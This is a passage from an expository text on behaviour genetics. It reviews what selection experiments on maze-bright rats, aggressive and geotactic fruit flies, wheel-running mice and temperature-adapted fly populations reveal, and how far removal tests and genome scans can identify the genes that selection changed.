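Searle also found that bright rats moved about more than dull rats in the maze but less in running wheels. The bright rats were more fearful in open spaces, while the dull rats were afraid of some of the maze's mechanical parts. Tryon had likewise noticed that the dull rats were more disturbed inside the maze and the bright ones more disturbed elsewhere. The machinery that kept human influence out of the test may therefore have affected the scores. If a moving part startled a rat into a blind alley, the counter recorded an error, and Tryon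 would have been selecting partly for calm around the machinery. Nobody has shown how much of the gap between bright and dull rats came from this.

Twenty years later Markowitz and Sorrells (1969), in *Performance of "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats on an automated visual discrimination task*, tested 25 descendants of the two lines, 14 bright and 11 dull. A rat had ten seconds to leave its compartment and reach the correct one of two others, or it received a shock through the floor. At first the lit compartment was correct, wherever it was. Once the rat had chosen correctly ten times in a row, the dark one became correct, and the rule reversed twice more. The dull rats needed an average of 92.7 trials to reach ten in a row, compared with 119.3 for the bright rats. The dull rats also made fewer errors, 37 against 51.

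Most of the gap came from a second group of only eleven rats, in which the dull line led by 48 trials, compared with about 11 in the first group. The two groups also differed in age, at about 120 and 200 days. The rats descended from lines that had gone many generations without selection, so they may have differed from Tryon's rats.

Markowitz and Sorrells had changed two things at once. Tryon's rats worked for food and found their way by position, while theirs avoided shock and judged by light. A brief further experiment helps to separate the two changes. It used the same apparatus but made left or right the correct answer, and the bright and dull lines did equally well. Shock alone therefore cannot explain why the dull rats did better when judging by light, because it should have helped them on the left-right task too. It might explain why the bright rats lost their usual advantage on a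 spatial task. Other visual experiments gave conflicting results. Petrinovich's dull rats needed 5 per cent fewer trials than his bright ones, but Fehmi and McGaugh found the bright rats better at telling horizontal stripes from vertical.

Fehmi and McGaugh, among others, also found that the bright rats' advantage apparently disappeared when trials were spread over a long time. This is puzzling because Tryon's bright rats excelled even though he left a whole day between runs. Either the descendants had changed or the advantage depended on something else about his maze.

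### The enzyme that did not fit

The experiment had only one bright line and one dull line. After twenty generations apart, two small breeding populations will differ in many ways by chance, and testing a hundred rats from each only measures those differences more precisely. Some of the differences between the lines may instead be correlated responses, which are changes in unselected traits that share causes with the selected one, but researchers cannot distinguish these from chance differences by comparing only two lines.

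The Berkeley psychologist David Krech and his colleagues faced this problem in the 1950s, when they found that descendants of the bright rats had more active cholinesterase in the cerebral cortex. This enzyme breaks down acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Krech's group proposed that high enzyme activity reflected high acetylcholine activity, and that signals therefore passed more efficiently in the bright rats' brains.

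To test this, they crossed the two lines and then mated the hybrids with each other. In the grandchildren, this should have separated genes that had been together in one line only by chance. Enzyme activity would then be unrelated to a rat's errors if the enzyme had nothing to do with learning, and higher activity should go with fewer errors if the proposal was right. Instead, rats with more enzyme activity tended to make more errors.

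The researchers then bred new lines for high and low enzyme activity, ignoring behaviour. This was close to an installation test, and again the rats with high activity generally did worse. Krech's colleagues suggested that separate genes controlled the enzyme and acetylcholine, and that Tryon's selection might have raised both. Raising the enzyme alone could break down acetylcholine too quickly. McClearn says that later results agreed with this revision, but the group devised it after its original prediction had failed twice. Without the crosses, the bright line's higher enzyme activity would have looked like good evidence for the wrong mechanism.

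### Heron's rats and the name of the trait

At about the same time as Tryon, W. T. Heron ran something closer to a replicate, breeding his own bright and dull lines from a different stock in a different automatic maze. His lines also differed to some degree in a second maze, but Tryon reports that early studies found no difference in activity, hunger, brain weight or speed of reaction to shock. The lack of a difference in activity makes it a little more likely that the activity differences between Tryon's own lines were incidental to maze running. But later tests found that Heron's bright rats ran faster and pressed a lever more often in a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal works for a reward, so his lines may have differed in drive or energy as well as in learning.

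Both projects selected rats for breeding by their scores in one maze, but described them as having more or less of an ability that might apply to any task. Tryon had evidence that the maze score and such an ability were different. When 141 unselected rats ran both his maze and another of similar design, their error scores correlated at 0.77, so one score accounted for about 59 per cent of the variation in the other. But at Stanford, maze errors did not correlate with how quickly rats opened a puzzle box or how well they learned to choose between light and dark. Tryon concluded that "there is no such fact as general learning ability" and that rats have many separate learning abilities.

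The rats may owe their scores to a preference for spatial cues, to hunger, or to calm around moving parts, so someone who looks for better memory or faster nerve signals throughout the brain might miss the mechanism of "maze brightness". Markowitz and Sorrells called the labels inappropriate and wanted researchers to name the kind of problem on which the lines differed. Tryon had given much the same advice, though he went on calling his rats bright and stupid. He wrote that an experimenter should define a behaviour by a specific measure in a given situation, such as "total blind entrances in a given 10-unit T-maze during 30 trials". "Maze learning" was acceptable shorthand only if the experimenter remembered that it meant that particular maze.

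Even an exactly defined score can combine different kinds of behaviour. In 1940 R. E. Harris examined how the errors of Heron's rats changed with practice. The bright rats chose the correct alley increasingly often. The dull rats' errors also fell at first, but their performance levelled off at about 50 per cent correct, no better than guessing between two alleys. They had learned not to re-enter the same wrong alley, but they never learned which alley was right. A mechanism for their dullness would have to account for both the initial improvement and the failure to learn the correct alley.

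## Flies bred for aggression

Krech's group had to cross whole lines of rats or breed new ones to test a suspected cause of maze-brightness. Fruit-fly researchers can do much more because a generation takes about two weeks, which lets a laboratory run several selected lines at once, and because stock collections hold thousands of strains that each have one known gene disrupted. Edwards, Rollmann and colleagues (2006), in *Quantitative Genomics of Aggressive Behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, used both advantages to look for genes behind aggression. They tested mutations in 19 candidate genes and found that 15 changed how much the flies fought. The strength of this evidence depends on how many genes would have passed the same test if nobody had selected any flies.

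### Selecting on two minutes of fighting

The flies descended from a wild population in Raleigh, North Carolina. To score a male, the researchers put him in a vial with three white-eyed males from a laboratory strain and left all four without food for 90 minutes. They then moved the flies to an arena with a droplet of food, waited two minutes and watched for two more. The male's score was the number of times he kicked, chased, charged or boxed another fly, or raised his wings at one, whether or not he started the encounter.

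In each generation the researchers scored 50 males per line and mated 20 of them with unselected females. They chose the 20 most aggressive males in two high lines, the 20 least aggressive in two low lines, and 20 regardless of score in two control lines. After 28 generations, high and low males differed by about 4.1 encounters in two minutes, or 3.3 times the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The heritability was only about 0.1, but both pairs of high and low lines responded at almost exactly the same rate, a comparison Tryon could not make because he had only one pair.

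Edwards and colleagues also checked whether they had selected for something other than aggression, such as hunger or restlessness. The lines did not differ significantly in resistance to starvation, activity, climbing, mating speed, lifespan, or tolerance of cold and alcohol. But with two lines of each kind, they could easily have missed a modest difference. They calculated that they would have missed a genetic correlation between aggression and mating speed weaker than about 0.3. Females in the high lines did become more aggressive, although nobody had selected them for it.

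### More than a thousand differences

The researchers then measured gene activity in whole flies with a microarray, a chip carrying probe sets that each detect the product of a particular gene. Of 18,800 probe sets, 1,539 gave readings that differed between the selection lines, mostly by much less than a factor of two. Selection probably acted on far fewer genes. As Edwards and colleagues point out, a single mutation with a subtle effect can change the activity of more than a hundred other genes, so a fairly small number of selected variants could have produced all these differences.

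Many of the differences were not specific to aggression either. The same laboratory had selected flies from the same base population for fast or slow mating and found 3,727 probe sets that differed. The two lists shared 878, whereas two random lists of those lengths would share about 305. *Quantitative genomics of locomotor behavior in Drosophila melanogaster* also describes gene families, including the cytochrome P450 enzymes, that changed in at least two of the selection experiments on different behaviours. Some genes may influence many behaviours, and others may readily change activity in any selected line.

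The list also lacked the genes that earlier work had connected with fly aggression, such as *fruitless* and *ebony*, and almost all the genes that affect serotonin and related signalling chemicals. Mutations in *fruitless* and *ebony* make flies more aggressive, so the behaviour depends on both genes. The selected lines may have differed in other genes while these two kept working as before, as *dctA* did in K-12 bacteria.

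### Fifteen out of nineteen

For the removal test, Edwards and colleagues used strains with a P-element, a mobile piece of DNA, inserted in or beside a candidate gene. Such an insertion usually disrupts the gene without destroying it. The strains were otherwise genetically almost identical to a control strain. Nine of the 19 insertions made the flies less aggressive, six made them more aggressive, and four had no significant effect. The researchers concluded that this high success rate validated their method of finding genes.

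Three years later Edwards, Zwarts and colleagues (2009), in *Mutations in many genes affect aggressive behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested 170 insertion strains and found 59 mutations that changed aggression. This gives a base rate, as ablating random components does for a network:

59 ÷ 170 ≈ 0.35

0.35 × 19 ≈ 6.6

If the 19 genes had the same 35 per cent chance of passing as arbitrary genes, six or seven should have passed. Fifteen did, and 15 or more would pass by luck only about once in 10,000 tries. Differences in gene activity between the selected lines therefore seem to have helped the researchers find genes that affect aggression, but perhaps half of the 15 would have passed anyway.

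The two experiments differed in several ways, however:

| | Candidate test, 2006 | Screen, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of strains | Gene activity differed between the selected lines | About half for the same reason; others because the gene affected another behaviour or had no known function |
| Observation | Eight males for two minutes | Eight males for one minute |
| Vials | 10 per mutant, 50 for the control | 20 per mutant, 20 for the control in each batch |
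| Correction for multiple tests | Across all 19 mutants | Within batches of one to seven mutants |
| Mutations that changed aggression | 15 of 19 (79%) | 59 of 170 (35%) |

The choice of strains matters most, because about half of those in the 2009 screen were candidates from the selection experiment. If candidates pass more often than other genes, the rate for arbitrary genes must be below 35 per cent, and the excess in 2006 was larger than calculated. But the candidates' share of the screen also casts doubt on the 79 per cent figure. If 79 per cent of the roughly 85 candidates among the 170 strains had passed, they alone would have produced about 67 successes, but the whole screen produced 59. Even if every success had come from a candidate, the candidates' pass rate would have been only about 69 per cent.

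The candidates did worse in 2009 than in 2006. The shorter observation may have hidden some effects, or the 19 genes tested first may have been unusually good or lucky choices. The stricter correction in 2006 should have made the difference smaller. The two experiments do not establish how large the candidates' advantage is. A fair estimate would require testing candidates and randomly chosen genes side by side, with testers who did not know which were which.

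The results for individual genes also varied. The 2009 paper describes all its genes as new to aggression, but three of them, *tramtrack*, *longitudinals lacking* and *CG14478*, had already passed in 2006. In 2006 the *tramtrack* mutants were less aggressive than the control and the *CG14478* mutants were more aggressive. In 2009 both effects were reversed. This need not be an error, since different insertions in one gene can have different effects. The 2009 screen included two insertions in *longitudinals lacking*, and one raised aggression while the other lowered it. Knowing which gene was disrupted is therefore not enough to tell whether a fly will fight more or less.

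A third experiment gives another reason for caution. Edwards, Ayroles and colleagues (2009), in *A transcriptional network associated with natural variation in Drosophila aggressive behavior*, compared 40 inbred lines from the Raleigh population, none of them selected for aggression. In groups of eight, the lines ranged from 3 to 77 encounters per two minutes, a much wider spread than between the low and high selected lines, which had 14 and 34. The researchers identified 266 candidate genes and tested 12, of which 9 affected aggression. Only 26 of the 266 had also been candidates in the selection experiment, no more than expected by chance.

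The two lists overlapped no more than expected by chance, yet their success rates were nearly the same, at 75 and 79 per cent. The group gives several possible reasons for the small overlap. For example, rare variants may differ between samples of the same population, and the selected flies were hungry and unmated when the researchers measured their gene activity, while the inbred flies were fed and mated. But if so many genes can affect aggression, a list can do well in removal tests without identifying the genes that selection changed.

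### A lower success rate, and a stronger mutant

Dierick and Greenspan (2006), in *Molecular analysis of flies selected for aggressive behavior*, reported a selection experiment with a very different success rate from these studies. They released 120 males and 60 females into a cage with 11 small patches of food and waited for the males to start defending the patches. They sucked the most aggressive males out through holes in the wall and used them to father the next generation. At first they chose males that won repeated encounters. After seven generations they chose only males that took part in the rarest and most violent fights, in which both flies rear up on their hind legs to box and tussle. They kept two aggressive lines and two neutral lines. For the neutral lines, they removed some of the most aggressive males and picked fathers at random from the rest.

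After 21 generations, pairs from the more aggressive selected line fought for 33 per cent of the observation time, compared with 1 per cent for the calmer neutral line. Gene activity in the flies' heads had changed much less clearly. Between any two of the four lines, 3.6 to 5.9 per cent of genes differed in activity at a significance level of 0.05, at which chance alone would produce 5 per cent. An aggressive line differed no more from a neutral line than the two aggressive lines differed from each other.

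The researchers therefore looked for genes that had changed in the same direction in both aggressive lines and lowered the significance level to 0.002, which left about 80 genes. With roughly 13,000 genes on the chip, up to about 26 could have reached that level by chance. The researchers then tested mutants for five of the genes, and flies with a mutation in one of them, *Cyp6a20*, fought more often.

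More than 20 other mutant and control strains showed no significant increase in fighting. This indicates that increased fighting was uncommon in this test, but it doesn't show that the candidates were better than other genes. If only one of 25 strains fought more, it would be among the five candidates one time in five by chance. The evidence for *Cyp6a20* itself is better because the gene was less active in the aggressive lines, so disrupting it should have increased fighting, and it did. Flies with one disrupted copy and one chromosome lacking the whole region also fought more, which makes it unlikely that a stray mutation elsewhere was responsible. Edwards and colleagues, by contrast, counted a change in either direction as a success.

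The *Cyp6a20* mutation still had a much smaller effect than selection. Fewer than half of the mutant pairs fought, compared with 123 of 160 pairs from the selected lines. Dierick and Greenspan suggested that the enzyme may break down pheromones, chemical signals between animals, and that mutants therefore react too strongly to other males, but did not test this. They also said that the four genes that had shown no effect might influence aggression only in combination with other changes in the selected lines.

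Geotaxis, the tendency to move up or down in response to gravity, gave a higher success rate. The behaviour geneticist Jerry Hirsch began selecting flies for it in 1958, using a maze in which each fly chose between up and down 15 times. Clayton (2016) reports in *Circadian and Geotactic Behaviors* that, after selection, the downward line had an average exit of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 16, compared with 12.1 for the upward line and 8.1 for an unselected strain. According to Clayton, Toma and colleagues compared gene activity in the heads of the two selected lines and tested the four genes with the most consistent differences. Mutations in three of them (*cry*, *Pdf* and *Pen*) changed geotaxis.

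*The Genetic Analysis of Negative Geotaxis Behavior in Drosophila Melanogaster* gives a base rate for geotaxis too. Of the 475 insertion strains tested, 24 climbed more than usual and 15 climbed less, or 8 per cent in all. At that rate, fewer than one of Toma's four genes would be expected to pass. But the 475 strains had ten seconds to climb a tube, while Toma's flies ran a maze, so the excess among Toma's genes is again only suggestive.

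For aggression, the base rate depends heavily on the test. *The need for unbiased genetic screens to dissect aggression in Drosophila melanogaster* (Huang and Dierick, 2022) describes a search through about 1,400 strains of flies with chemically induced mutations. The researchers first looked for damaged wings, a sign that males housed together have been fighting. They found 40 such strains, but only five proved more aggressive in a direct test. That is less than 0.4 per cent of the strains, even though the mutants they sequenced had about 30 altered protein-coding sequences each. The search could detect only increases in aggression strong enough to damage wings. A screen that counts any measurable change in either direction will find far more genes, so the figure of 35 per cent applies only to tests much like the one that produced it.

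### A gene that matters and a gene that changed

Even a perfect removal test shows only that aggression can depend on a gene. For selection to have acted through that gene, the starting population must have contained different versions of it, those versions must have affected aggression, and one of them must have become more common in the selected lines. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* notes more generally that experiments with induced mutations do not necessarily find the genes responsible for differences within or between populations.

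*Male-specific RNA 87F*, one of the 15 successes in 2006, has a role in electron transport, which cells use to obtain energy. Flies with a disrupted copy fought less, perhaps because fighting takes energy. They might have fought less even if the gene had played no part in the 28 generations of selection. The gene's activity did differ between the lines, but a change in another gene could have caused that, as could hitchhiking, which also complicates genome scans.

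*Cyp6a20* was about a third less active in Dierick and Greenspan's selected flies than in the neutral lines, whereas its activity fell by 85 to 92 per cent in the mutants. A severe loss can have an effect that a mild reduction does not, so the mutants do not show how much the mild reduction contributed to the selected flies' aggression. A more direct test would be to find the DNA variant behind the reduction and put it into unselected flies. Edwards and colleagues wrote that separating causes from consequences would require mapping the regions of the genome responsible for the difference between their own lines.

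### Mutations that changed nearly everything else

Researchers had already measured many of the 170 insertion strains for other traits, so Edwards and colleagues could look for pleiotropy, the effect of one gene on several traits. Of the 59 mutations that changed aggression, 55 also changed at least one other trait, such as bristle number, sleep, sense of smell, resistance to starvation, or startle response. Thirty-six of them changed two or more.

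This seems to conflict with the 2006 result that selection had affected little besides aggression. The group's explanation is that the side effects point in different directions. If one mutation that raises aggression also lengthens sleep and another shortens it, selecting for both leaves average sleep about the same. The measurements fit this fairly well. Across the strains, aggression had no significant correlation with bristle number, smell, starvation resistance or sleep, and its correlation with the startle response was only 0.29. A selected line can therefore look normal in every trait except the chosen one even if almost none of the genes involved is specific to that trait. Hirsch's geotaxis lines show a side effect that did not cancel out. *cry* and *Pdf* are both involved in the fly's daily clock, and Clayton found that in constant darkness the downward line's daily cycle was longer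 by roughly 15 to 25 minutes. (With one line in each direction, chance could also have produced this difference.)

The researchers removed the P-elements from nine of the aggression mutant strains to see whether normal behaviour would return. It did in seven, which is good evidence that those insertions had caused the change. All nine strains had altered activity of the disrupted gene somewhere in the body or at some stage of development, but only four had it in the adult head. A study confined to adult heads, like Dierick and Greenspan's, could miss the other five.

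They also measured the mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures involved in learning. Other researchers had found that blocking the output of these structures nearly abolishes aggression. Eight of the nine mutants had lobes of abnormal length or width, and in the strain with a disrupted *sugarless* gene, three of ten brains had fused lobes. But the measurements did not correlate with aggression across the nine strains, so they do not show that the mutations change aggression by changing the mushroom bodies. The most common abnormality, a wider alpha lobe, appeared both in flies that fought more than the control and in flies that fought less.

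## Mice bred for running and flies adapted to new temperatures

The laboratories that bred flies for aggression had no more than two lines in each direction, too few to tell whether the same selection usually changes the same genes. A mouse colony in California has more, with four lines bred for running, and a series of fly experiments, mostly from an institute in Vienna, has up to ten populations adapting to a new temperature. In both, the replicates came to perform much alike while their genomes changed in different ways. Researchers have also struggled to identify the changes that mattered by comparing DNA alone.

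### Four lines of running mice

The High Runner experiment began in 1993 with 224 mice from a genetically varied laboratory stock. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* (Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues, 2024) describes how the mice bred at random for two generations and then founded eight closed lines of ten pairs each. The researchers chose four lines at random for selection and kept the other four as controls. At six to eight weeks old, each mouse gets a running wheel for six days, and a sensor counts the turns. In the selected lines, the researchers breed the male and the female from each family that ran the most on days five and six. In the control lines, they choose a male and a female from each family regardless of running. They never mate brothers with sisters.

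Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues explain in *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* (2026) that the count starts late because mice may at first be wary of a new object. Tryon's maze scores may have partly measured fear of the machinery, and the High Runner count reduces that risk. The count still reflects both how much a mouse wants to run and how well it can.

The selected lines stopped improving after 17 to 27 generations. By then they ran 2.5 to 3 times as far per day as the controls, and after more than 100 generations they still run about three times as far. On average they also have larger hearts, more endurance on a treadmill, and altered dopamine signalling, which affects motivation.

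All four lines run about equally far, but with different combinations of speed and running time. *Trade-offs in muscle physiology in selectively bred high runner mice* (Castro, Garland and colleagues, 2022) reports that at generation 43, line 3 ran fastest and for the shortest time, while line 8 ran slowest and for the longest. Line 3 also has "mini-muscles", which are calf muscles of about half the usual mass with far fewer fast-contracting fibres. Some mice in line 6 have them too, but none in lines 7 and 8. According to *Inter-individual variation in adaptations to endurance and resistance exercise training*, a review of exercise genetics, Xu and Garland found a different set of chromosome regions associated with activity in each of the four lines.

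A trade-off between muscle speed and endurance does not seem to explain the difference between lines 3 and 8. Castro and colleagues electrically stimulated the calf muscles of 31 females from generation 90 and found that faster muscles did tire sooner, but the faster-running line had the slower muscles. In line 3, which had run fastest, the muscles shortened at no more than 25 millimetres per second and kept 98 per cent of their initial force over repeated contractions. In line 8, they shortened at up to 50 millimetres per second and kept only 36 per cent. The running data came from 47 generations earlier, so the lines may have changed in the meantime. If they did not, something other than the calf muscles must determine whether a line runs fast or long.

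Mice in line 3 have small, tireless muscles, but mice in lines 7 and 8 run as far without them. The trait became universal in line 3 only between generations 22 and 36, when the lines had mostly stopped improving. Someone who had studied only line 3 might have wrongly concluded that selection makes mice run far by giving them these muscles.

### Genetic signals before and after the plateau

Hillis and colleagues compared the genomes of the eight lines at generation 22, when most of the selected lines were reaching their limit, and at generation 61. They examined millions of SNPs, positions where some individuals have a different DNA letter from others, and looked for regions where the four selected lines differed consistently from the four controls. They found 258 such regions at generation 22 and only 11 at generation 61, and the strongest signals hardly overlapped, although they had expected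 to find much the same regions both times.

Part of the change could be due to genetic drift, the random fluctuation in how common variants are, which is strongest in small populations. Drift can make the control lines differ from one another, which makes a consistent difference between them and the selected lines harder to see. To estimate how much of the change drift could explain, the researchers simulated the breeding programme, including a physical limit on running. In the simulations, 31.5 per cent of the sites that were significant at generation 22 were still significant at generation 61, or 22.7 per cent when the researchers added sampling and sequencing errors. In the real mice, only 9 per cent were still significant. The simulations also produced slightly more signals at generation 61 than at generation 22.

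The researchers suggest that "genetic churn" continues after running has reached its limit. In their hypothetical example, joint pain stops a mouse from running further, and any five of ten favourable variants are enough to reach that point, which gives 252 possible combinations of five. A line that has seven can lose two without running less, so selection maintains the distance without preserving any particular set of variants.

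The drop from 258 regions to 11 probably exaggerates the change. The researchers found 1,184 significant SNPs at generation 22, fewer than five per region on average, and 1,449 in just 11 regions at generation 61. Selection usually carries neighbouring SNPs along with the favoured one, so an isolated SNP may be a sampling accident. When the researchers kept only regions with many significant SNPs or a very strong signal, 13 remained at generation 22 and 5 at generation 61. Only one of those 13 was still detectable at generation 61. An earlier, more sensitive analysis of generation 61 had found 13 regions, 7 of which also appeared at generation 22, though several rested on just a few SNPs. The signals therefore changed a great deal but not completely, and a list of candidates from a single generation would have depended heavily on which generation was sequenced.

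### Crossing two lines to break the plateau

A selected line might stop improving if its best runners leave fewer offspring. Whitehead and colleagues housed each of 100 pairs of mice together for life, some from the selected lines and some from the controls. They found no significant difference in lifespan or in the number of young weaned. The cages had no wheels, so this does not show whether running itself shortens life or reduces the number of young.

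Another possibility is that each small line has lost some useful variants by chance. Two lines will usually have lost different ones, so crossing them should restore some of the variation. In *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* (2024), Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland crossed lines 7 and 8 after 68 generations and selected the hybrids for nine more. Bult and Lynch had already succeeded with this approach in mice bred for nest-building, where all four hybrid lines passed the old limit within about ten generations.

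The first hybrids between two lines of mice bred for running ran further than the average of the two parent lines. The advantage faded, and from the sixth generation the males ran no further than the parent lines. The heritability of distance in the hybrid line was about 0.06, not clearly different from zero, so the breeder's equation predicts little or no response to selection.

The time the hybrids spent running was still somewhat heritable, with a heritability of about 0.15. Hiramatsu and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to a trade-off between time and speed. In the hybrids, variants that increased one tended to reduce the other, with a genetic correlation of −0.58. In the original mice the estimate was +0.49, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A variant that makes a mouse run 10 per cent faster for 10 per cent less time changes the distance by a factor of 1.1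 × 0.9 = 0.99, so selection on distance has almost no effect on it.

This is only one hybrid line, and a difference in procedure may matter. Bult and Lynch let their hybrids mate at random for three generations before selecting again, which gave the two sets of variants more time to mix. If the trade-off is the real obstacle, a list of genes would not reveal the mechanism, because it lies in how variants affect the two components of the score.

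### Sequencing populations after they evolve

Fly researchers can run larger experiments. In "evolve and resequence" studies, they keep several populations under a new condition for many generations and, as in Lenski's experiment, don't choose which individuals breed. They then sequence DNA pooled from hundreds of flies and compare how common each variant was before and after.

Tobler, Franssen and colleagues started ten populations of about 1,000 flies each from the descendants of 113 females caught in Portugal (*Massive Habitat-Specific Genomic Response in D. melanogaster Populations during Experimental Evolution*, 2013). Five lived in a hot regime, alternating between 18 and 28 °C, and five in a cold one, alternating between 10 and 20 °C. After about 15 generations, roughly 17,000 SNPs in the hot populations and 3,500 in the cold ones had changed in frequency more than expected from drift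 alone.

Some of the candidates reflected real adaptation to temperature. Genes already known to affect heat tolerance were over-represented only among the hot candidates, and genes for cold tolerance only among the cold ones. But selection could hardly have acted separately on thousands of sites in 15 generations, and Tobler and colleagues concluded that most of the candidates were false positives caused by hitchhiking.

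Hitchhiking can quickly fill a list of candidate variants with harmless ones. Suppose a population starts with 100 founder chromosomes, one of which carries a variant that helps flies in the heat. The million DNA letters beside it contain 40 harmless variants that no other founder has. All 41 variants start at 1 per cent. Flies inherit the stretch mostly in one piece, so as the helpful variant spreads to 30 per cent of the chromosomes, the harmless ones spread with it.

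Only recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, can separate them. Say that in each generation there is a 2 per cent chance of an exchange between the helpful variant and the far end of the stretch. The share of copies still in one piece after 15 generations is

0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74

Even the most distant harmless variant therefore reaches at least 0.74 × 30 ≈ 22 per cent. A genome comparison finds 41 variants that have become 20 to 30 times as common, and 40 of them have no effect. Replicates don't solve the problem if they all start from the same 100 chromosomes, because the harmless variants start out beside the helpful one in every population.

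Tobler and colleagues found a real case of this kind on the right arm of chromosome 3. A stretch of about a million DNA letters, less than 1 per cent of the genome, contained 281 of the 2,000 strongest hot candidates. These candidates had risen in frequency by about 27 percentage points on average, and 118 of the rising variants in the stretch had started below 1 per cent.

Inversions make hitchhiking worse. An inversion is a stretch of chromosome that is reversed in some flies. It hardly recombines with the normal version, so the variants inside it stay together. Three large inversions overlap on one chromosome arm, which held about 80 per cent of the top candidates from the hot populations and 40 per cent of those from the cold ones. One of the inversions had become more common in all three hot populations the researchers examined, and another in all three cold ones.

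The group also sequenced two more populations from each regime and found the same candidates far more often than expected by chance. This agreement dropped substantially when the researchers excluded inversions and other regions with little recombination. The remaining agreement was about as strong overall as in short introns, pieces of genes that cells cut out before making a protein and that selection probably doesn't affect. At least some of the repetition therefore came from harmless variants that had hitchhiked with selected ones in every population.

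### Different variants, similar flies

The Vienna group later worked more with a related fly, *Drosophila simulans*, which lacks such inversions and recombines more. In *Shifting the paradigm in Evolve and Resequence studies*, Barghi and Schlötterer (2019) argue that researchers should look for haplotype blocks instead of counting single SNPs. These are stretches of chromosome whose variants change in frequency together, so each block may represent one target of selection.

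Barghi, Tobler and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic redundancy fuels polygenic adaptation in Drosophila*, applied both ideas. They kept ten populations of 1,000 flies in the 18 to 28 °C regime and sequenced them every ten generations. After 60 generations they had 52,199 candidate SNPs, which they reduced to 99 blocks. They confirmed 95 of these blocks by sequencing individual chromosomes.

After more than 100 generations, the evolved flies laid more eggs in the heat than their ancestors did. The females had less body fat and a higher resting metabolic rate, and the ten populations did not differ significantly from one another in either trait. The populations were much less alike genetically. Most of the 99 blocks became clearly more common in only four to six populations, and just one became more common in all ten.

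The ten real populations varied more than simulated ones in which chance could remove rare variants before selection had time to act on them. The simulations gave each variant the same advantage in every population, and most variants spread in seven to nine of the ten. Genetic redundancy is a better explanation than chance loss. The founders had more favourable variants than the flies needed, and once a population has enough of them, the rest bring little further benefit, as in the joint-pain example. Separately trained neural networks can likewise reach the same behaviour by different algorithms.

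Redundancy weakens a common rule in this field, that a signal counts only if it repeats across populations. On average, 53 of the 99 blocks rose in each population, so a given block had about a 0.54 chance of rising in any one of them. If the populations were independent, the chance of its rising in all of three populations would be

0.54³ ≈ 0.16

A researcher with three replicates who required the signal in all of them would miss about 84 per cent of blocks like these. Repetition is still good evidence against drift, but a signal seen in only some populations may be just as real. A repeated signal may also come from a hitchhiker, as the hot and cold populations showed.

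How often the signals repeat depends partly on the founders. In *Highly Parallel Genomic Selection Response in Replicated Drosophila melanogaster Populations*, Burny, Nolte and colleagues (2021) started with two inbred strains, which left the flies few genetic alternatives. After 20 generations at 29 °C, many genomic regions had changed in the same way in ten replicates. Some other populations also seem to have few options. *A simple genetic basis of adaptation to a novel thermal environment* (Mallard, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple genetic change underlay extensive changes in metabolism in *D. simulans* after about 60 generations in the heat.

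Even a genetic signal that repeats within one environment and is absent from another can be misleading. In *A striking mismatch between genomic and phenotypic selection responses*, Xiao, Duarri-Redondo and colleagues (2026) kept five fly populations at a constant 23 °C and five in a regime that fluctuated between 18 and 28 °C. When they tested both groups in both regimes, the groups' fitness had increased by nearly the same amount. The flies had probably adapted mainly to life in the laboratory, which both groups shared. Yet about 93 per cent of the significant SNPs were specific to one regime, which would normally suggest adaptation to different temperatures.

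Xiao and colleagues suggest that temperature influenced which of many interchangeable variants spread, because their side effects were harmful in one regime but not the other. In their simulations, only a model with such side effects reproduced both results. Variants that rose only in the fluctuating regime might therefore seem to help flies cope with fluctuating temperatures, when most of them helped with something else.

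### How large an experiment has to be

Researchers can use simulations to check how often a genome comparison finds the favoured variant, because they choose that variant themselves. Baldwin-Brown, Long and Thornton (2014), in *The Power to Detect Quantitative Trait Loci Using Resequenced, Experimentally Evolved Populations*, simulated a stretch of a million DNA letters with one favoured variant and varied the design of the experiment. They express the strength of selection as the selection coefficient, s, which is roughly the variant's proportional advantage in reproduction, so s = 0.1 means an advantage of about 10 per cent.

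To find the stretch of DNA and identify the exact variant at least 80 per cent of the time, an experiment needed a selection coefficient of at least 0.1, 500 different founder chromosomes, and 25 selected populations with 1,000 breeding animals in each. With an equal number of control populations, a laboratory would have to maintain 50,000 flies. At this strength of selection, 100 generations, or a little over three years for flies, worked better than 500 or 1,000, because the favoured variant had mostly spread through the selected populations by then and further generations only added drift. With a selection coefficient of 0.05, 500 generations worked best.

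| | Selected populations | Animals in each | Founders | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated design with about 80% success | 25 | 1,000 | 500 chromosomes | 100 |
| High Runner mice | 4 | about 20 breeders | 10 pairs per line | 22 and 61 |
| Hot-regime flies (Tobler and colleagues) | 5, of which 3 gave the candidate list | 1,000 | lines from 113 females | about 15 |
| *D. simulans* (Barghi and colleagues) | 10 | 1,000 | 202 lines | 60 |

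Experiments on real fly populations also have less power than the table suggests. Many flies leave few offspring or none, so drift affected the populations that Barghi and colleagues studied as strongly as it would affect a population of fewer than 300 equally successful breeders.

The number of founder chromosomes matters mainly because of hitchhiking. With few founders, the favoured variant's neighbours rise in frequency along with it almost everywhere, so it is hard to tell them apart. In one of the best simulated designs, with s = 0.05, researchers who had found the right stretch could identify the exact variant 76 per cent of the time with 100 founder chromosomes, but only 4 per cent of the time with four.

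Baldwin-Brown and colleagues then estimated how likely the designs of six published experiments were to detect a stretch of genome containing a favoured variant with s = 0.05, without having to identify the variant itself. The chance was 19 per cent for one design, 1.4 per cent for another, and zero for the other four, which had only two or three replicates. These estimates are somewhat unfair to the original studies, which used different statistical tests and thresholds. Selection can also be much stronger than the simulations assumed, especially when a breeder chooses the parents. Estimates of s from selected chickens range from 0.19 to 0.93, so the mouse experiment may have done better than its small lines suggest.

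Kofler and Schlötterer (2013), in *A Guide for the Design of Evolve and Resequencing Studies*, simulated large parts of the fly genome with 150 favoured variants and checked how many of the highest-ranked candidates were genuine. With three populations of 500 flies and 60 generations, at most about two of the top ten were genuine. With ten populations of 2,000 flies and 120 generations, as many as seven or eight of the top ten were, along with about half of the top 100. Under very strong selection (s = 0.5), even the larger design found only one or two genuine variants in the top ten, because the favoured stretches of the genome spread before recombination could break them up.

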